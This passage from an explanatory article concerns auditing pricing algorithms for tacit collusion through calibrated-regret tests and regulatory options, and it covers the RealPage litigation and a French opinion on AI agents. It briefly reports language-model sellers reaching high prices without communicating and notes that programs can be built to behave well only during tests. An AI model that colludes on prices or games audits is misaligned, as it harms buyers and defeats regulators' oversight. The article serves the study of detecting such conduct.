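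Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned slightly less, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. But the seller could have earned about 0.197 by keeping the price of 0.30 for the buyers it recognised and replacing 0.66 with 0.52. Its calibrated regret is therefore about 0.019 per buyer, so an audit of calibrated regret can detect the collusion.

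Sellers whose prices move together for innocent reasons can also have no calibrated regret. Hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. If each hotel prices as profitably as possible on every day of the week, none has any regret.

### The transcript and the test

To be auditable, a seller keeps a transcript that records, for each period, the probability with which its program would choose each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. According to Hartline and colleagues, the seller can use cryptography to convince the regulator that it drew the price from those probabilities.

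The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given period. Suppose a program charges 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and sells 6 units whenever it charges 5. The auditor enters 6/0.1 = 60 units for the price of 5 in the periods when the program charges it, and 0 in all other periods. Over many periods these entries average 6, the correct sales per period at a price of 5.

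The auditor may know only a range for the seller's cost, so the calculation uses whichever cost in the range gives the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin for error, which is larger if the seller rarely tried some of the prices. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regulator's target. With enough data, the test has two guarantees, each with a probability of at least 1 − α:

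- A seller with true regret of at most r passes, provided that it tried every price often enough.
- A seller fails if its regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range.

Between r and 2r, either result is possible.

A seller whose program doesn't try every price can pick a price at random in, say, 5 per cent of periods and follow its program in the rest. This raises its regret by at most 5 per cent of the highest price, provided the program still performs well when it sits out some periods at random, as no-regret programs do.

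"Enough data" can be a great deal. If there are k possible prices, the highest is P, and the seller charges each with a probability of at least π, the number of periods that suffices is

2 · ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)².

For a target of 10 per cent of the highest price, 95 per cent confidence, and random prices in 5 per cent of periods, the formula gives about 6.8 million periods for two prices and 37 billion for 15. A period can be a single customer's visit, so a large online shop might reach 6.8 million, but hardly anyone could reach 37 billion. The formula gives an upper bound, and a smaller sample may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues, who refined the audit in 2025, acknowledge that it suits online markets with very frequent sales better than others.

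### Prices the seller never tried

The refined audit doesn't require a seller to try every price. A shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, avoid the number 13, or know from experience that some prices would lose money. For an untried price, the auditor now assumes the largest sales consistent with the data. Since a higher price never increases sales, these equal the sales at the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Regret calculated from these assumed sales is called pessimistic regret, and the two guarantees still hold when it replaces true regret.

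In the market with demand 12 − 2p + r, suppose that both sellers charge 4, the competitive price, and sell 8 units each. If seller 1 never tries 4.01, the auditor assumes it would have sold 8 units at that price too, which adds only 0.08 to its regret. If it never tries any price from 4.01 to 5, the auditor assumes it would have sold 8 units at 5 for a profit of 40, when it would actually have sold 6 units for a profit of 30. A perfectly competitive seller then appears to have a regret of at least 8. The seller can safely skip prices just above those it tries, and prices so low that they would earn less even if everybody bought, but it still has to experiment with the rest.

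Hartline and colleagues prove that any method that reliably avoids underestimating regret must be at least this pessimistic about missing data. In the two-price market, a seller that always charges L has no regret, but an auditor cannot establish this from the seller's own records until the seller has tried H.

The refinement also helps if the seller kept no record of its probabilities. If its program changes them slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often the seller set each price over a period. Nobody has yet designed a test of whether a program changes its probabilities slowly enough for this.

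### Passing with high prices, failing with low ones

A seller can pass the audit while prices are high if the regulator's range of possible costs is too wide. In the market above, if two sellers both charge 5 and have zero costs, each has a regret of 1.125. If their costs were 1.50, 5 would be the competitive price and their regret would be 0, so a regulator that cannot rule out costs of 1.50 has to pass them. If the regulator can show that costs are at most 1, the lowest regret it can attribute to them is 0.125, which would fail a strict enough target.

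Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of two Q-learners that stored one value for each price and kept no record of past prices. The sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, Seller 1 would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The program had been given the true cost and was not designed to deceive anyone.

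Sellers can also fail the audit by charging too little. Two sellers in a price war at 3 earn 27 each, and either could have earned 28.125 by charging 3.75. Their regret is 1.125, the same as at 5, because regret measures the profit a seller missed, whether its price was too high or too low. Assuming higher costs increases their regret. With a range of costs from 0 to 1.50, the sellers at 5 would pass and those at 3 would fail. Hartline and colleagues accept that a program that optimises badly may fail without colluding, because good programs are readily available. A seller that cuts prices to win customers for later might object.

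A regulator that tested sellers for best-in-hindsight regret would miss more collusion than one that tested for calibrated regret. Many learning programs nearly always charge whichever price would have earned the most so far. The refined paper proves that, in some markets, a rival can steer such a program into charging high prices for a constant share of all periods. Neither seller has any special information, both earn more than they would under competition, and both end up with almost no best-in-hindsight regret. This could not happen if both had almost no calibrated regret, because their prices would then approach a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of prices, possibly based on shared information, in which no seller can gain by replacing one of its prices with another.

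It matters that *both* sellers meet the standard. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, seller 2 charged 10 or 5 depending on a coin toss, and seller 1 learned to charge 9. Seller 1 has no regret, but seller 2 earned 2.5 per period and would have earned 8 by charging 8 each time, so its regret is 5.5. Auditing both would expose seller 2, even though the reward-and-punishment formula is false for it.

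The audit covers only one run of a seller's program. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin at the start to choose between a collusive strategy and a competitive one, and the coin selects the competitive one. The seller passes, even if the regulator learns about the coin. Hartline and colleagues defend this result by proving that no method can reliably estimate the regret of the whole program, including the coin toss, from its records, because the records contain nothing about the branch that did not run.

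### Requiring a proof instead

US competition law has two ways of judging a practice. A per se rule makes it illegal without any inquiry into its effects, while the rule of reason weighs its purpose, effects and context. Hartline and colleagues classify the possible rules for pricing programs as follows:

| Rule | What the regulator examines | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ban pricing programs in a market | whether a seller uses one | per se |
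| Require a proof that the program meets a formal specification | the program and the proof | per se |
| Read the source code and judge it in context | the program | rule of reason |
| Require the program to pass fixed tests | responses to standard inputs | per se |
| Test the program on inputs chosen for its market | responses to those inputs | rule of reason |
| Require a monitoring "wrapper" around the program | whether the wrapper is in place | per se |
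| Require sellers to pass the regret audit | records of prices and sales | per se |
| Combine the audit with an investigation of costs | records and costs | rule of reason |

The 2024 paper gives reasons for auditing a seller's records rather than its program. Reading code is expensive and may expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about how it behaves. A seller can also design a program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A proof would avoid this last problem because it covers every input in the model.

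If the specification were in AMC, each seller would have to submit a game structure in which its own program determines its moves and its rivals can make any available move. It would also have to show that the software it uses behaves as the structure describes. This would be feasible for a Q-learner that has stopped learning. A program that kept learning might need a new proof after every change, and a seller that used a language model could offer only test results.

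The regulator would have to write the formula, and the obvious candidates fail. It could ban programs for which the reward-and-punishment formula is true at HH, but that would leave the always-high program legal, along with programs that delay their punishment. It could instead compare two runs and require a seller to charge the same price whatever its rival charges, but that would prohibit the seller from cutting its price to compete with a cheaper rival.

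Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed the wrapper in 2023. Hartline and colleagues describe it as a monitoring program that a seller attaches to its pricing program so that the two together meet a no-regret standard. Two wrapped sellers in the two-price market could not charge H forever, since each would accumulate a regret of 2 per period. Unlike a proof, the wrapper does not require anyone to understand the pricing program, which could even be a language model. But the wrapper only controls regret, so a wrapped seller might still occasionally punish a rival. If the standard were best-in-hindsight regret, rivals could also exploit the seller in the way just described.

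### The agreement requirement

Most of what these methods could detect is legal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful", a passage that Hartline and colleagues quote. Rulings from 1939 and 1946 had found illegal collusion without explicit communication, but later courts have wanted evidence of an agreement. They may infer an agreement from parallel prices if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

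Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1988 that courts tolerate such pricing because they can hardly devise a remedy for it, not because it is desirable. He asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The formula that compares two runs would express such an order exactly, but the order would still be hard to use as a remedy.

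Proof that a program rewards and punishes would therefore not establish a violation by itself. It might support an inference of agreement, especially if a seller chose the program knowing what it did. If the programs are two Q-learners that were trained separately, there may have been no agreement between anyone.

### RealPage

Enforcers have made the most progress where sellers share a supplier and its data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords need not follow the recommendations, but that critics object to the use of confidential data to produce them. In a filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the US Department of Justice treats the licences as the agreement, because competing landlords licensed the same products, supplied them with nonpublic data, and understood that this would probably align their rents. The government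 does not need to show that any landlord punished another for charging less.

The settlements restrict the information that rent-setting software can use. According to the US Department of Justice, the proposed judgment against RealPage would bar its software from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions. Data used to train the software would have to be at least 12 months old and could not come from current leases. RealPage would also have to stop its market surveys. A Department of Justice judgment for one landlord prohibits the landlord's own software from using outside nonpublic data or pooling such data between properties with different owners.

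An analyst could express part of this by comparing two runs. If the runs differ only in competitors' current nonpublic data, the recommended rent must be the same. This requirement is much easier to justify than a ban on any response to rivals, because a landlord can still react to advertised rents. For the same reason, it would not stop tacit collusion between programs that watch posted prices, such as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners.

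The litigation was still going on in several courts in late 2026:

- **The federal case.** The government proposed its settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It was defending the terms against criticism in May 2026, according to Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. It filed the proposed judgment against Willow Bridge in July.
- **State cases.** In June, a judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports. RealPage argued that its federal settlement left other states nothing to sue over, which Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* says they disputed. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court let a group of states continue against RealPage and three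 landlords.
- **Renters' claims.** A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Five attorneys general may still seek fines and injunctions, but Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that these settlements bar them from claiming on behalf of their residents.

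A July 2026 Third Circuit decision about Atlantic City hotels suggests what a plaintiff needs at the start of a case. The court revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed. According to Morrison Foerster, it was enough to allege that the hotels gave current nonpublic data to a common pricing platform, knew that their competitors did too, and followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. In September, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

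Some legislators have extended their rules beyond the use of nonpublic data. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting the prices the method recommends. It also lets a plaintiff begin a case without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. Because the law still requires a common method, it largely doesn't cover sellers that each train their own program.

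### The French opinion on AI agents

*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), the French competition authority's opinion on the whole AI agent sector, considers collusion between agents. Several companies raised the risk during the authority's consultation, but thought it would arise only if agents began to set prices for online shops and negotiate them for buyers. Sellers' agents might then coordinate tacitly, especially if there were few different agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market in May 2026.

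The authority called the risk uncertain. It concluded that the role of agents was still too narrow for algorithmic cartels, because agents could not yet negotiate or truly act for a buyer in a purchase. Services that complete purchases for buyers were not available in France at the time. The authority mainly advised applying existing law fully, and it asked public bodies to pay more attention to technical analysis of agents, including through experiments.

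This reasoning fits shopping assistants better than pricing software. The language-model sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments reached high prices without negotiating with anyone. The number of different models is also an uncertain guide to the risk. In Lee's experiments, a market with four copies of one DeepSeek model stayed much closer to competition than a market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers.
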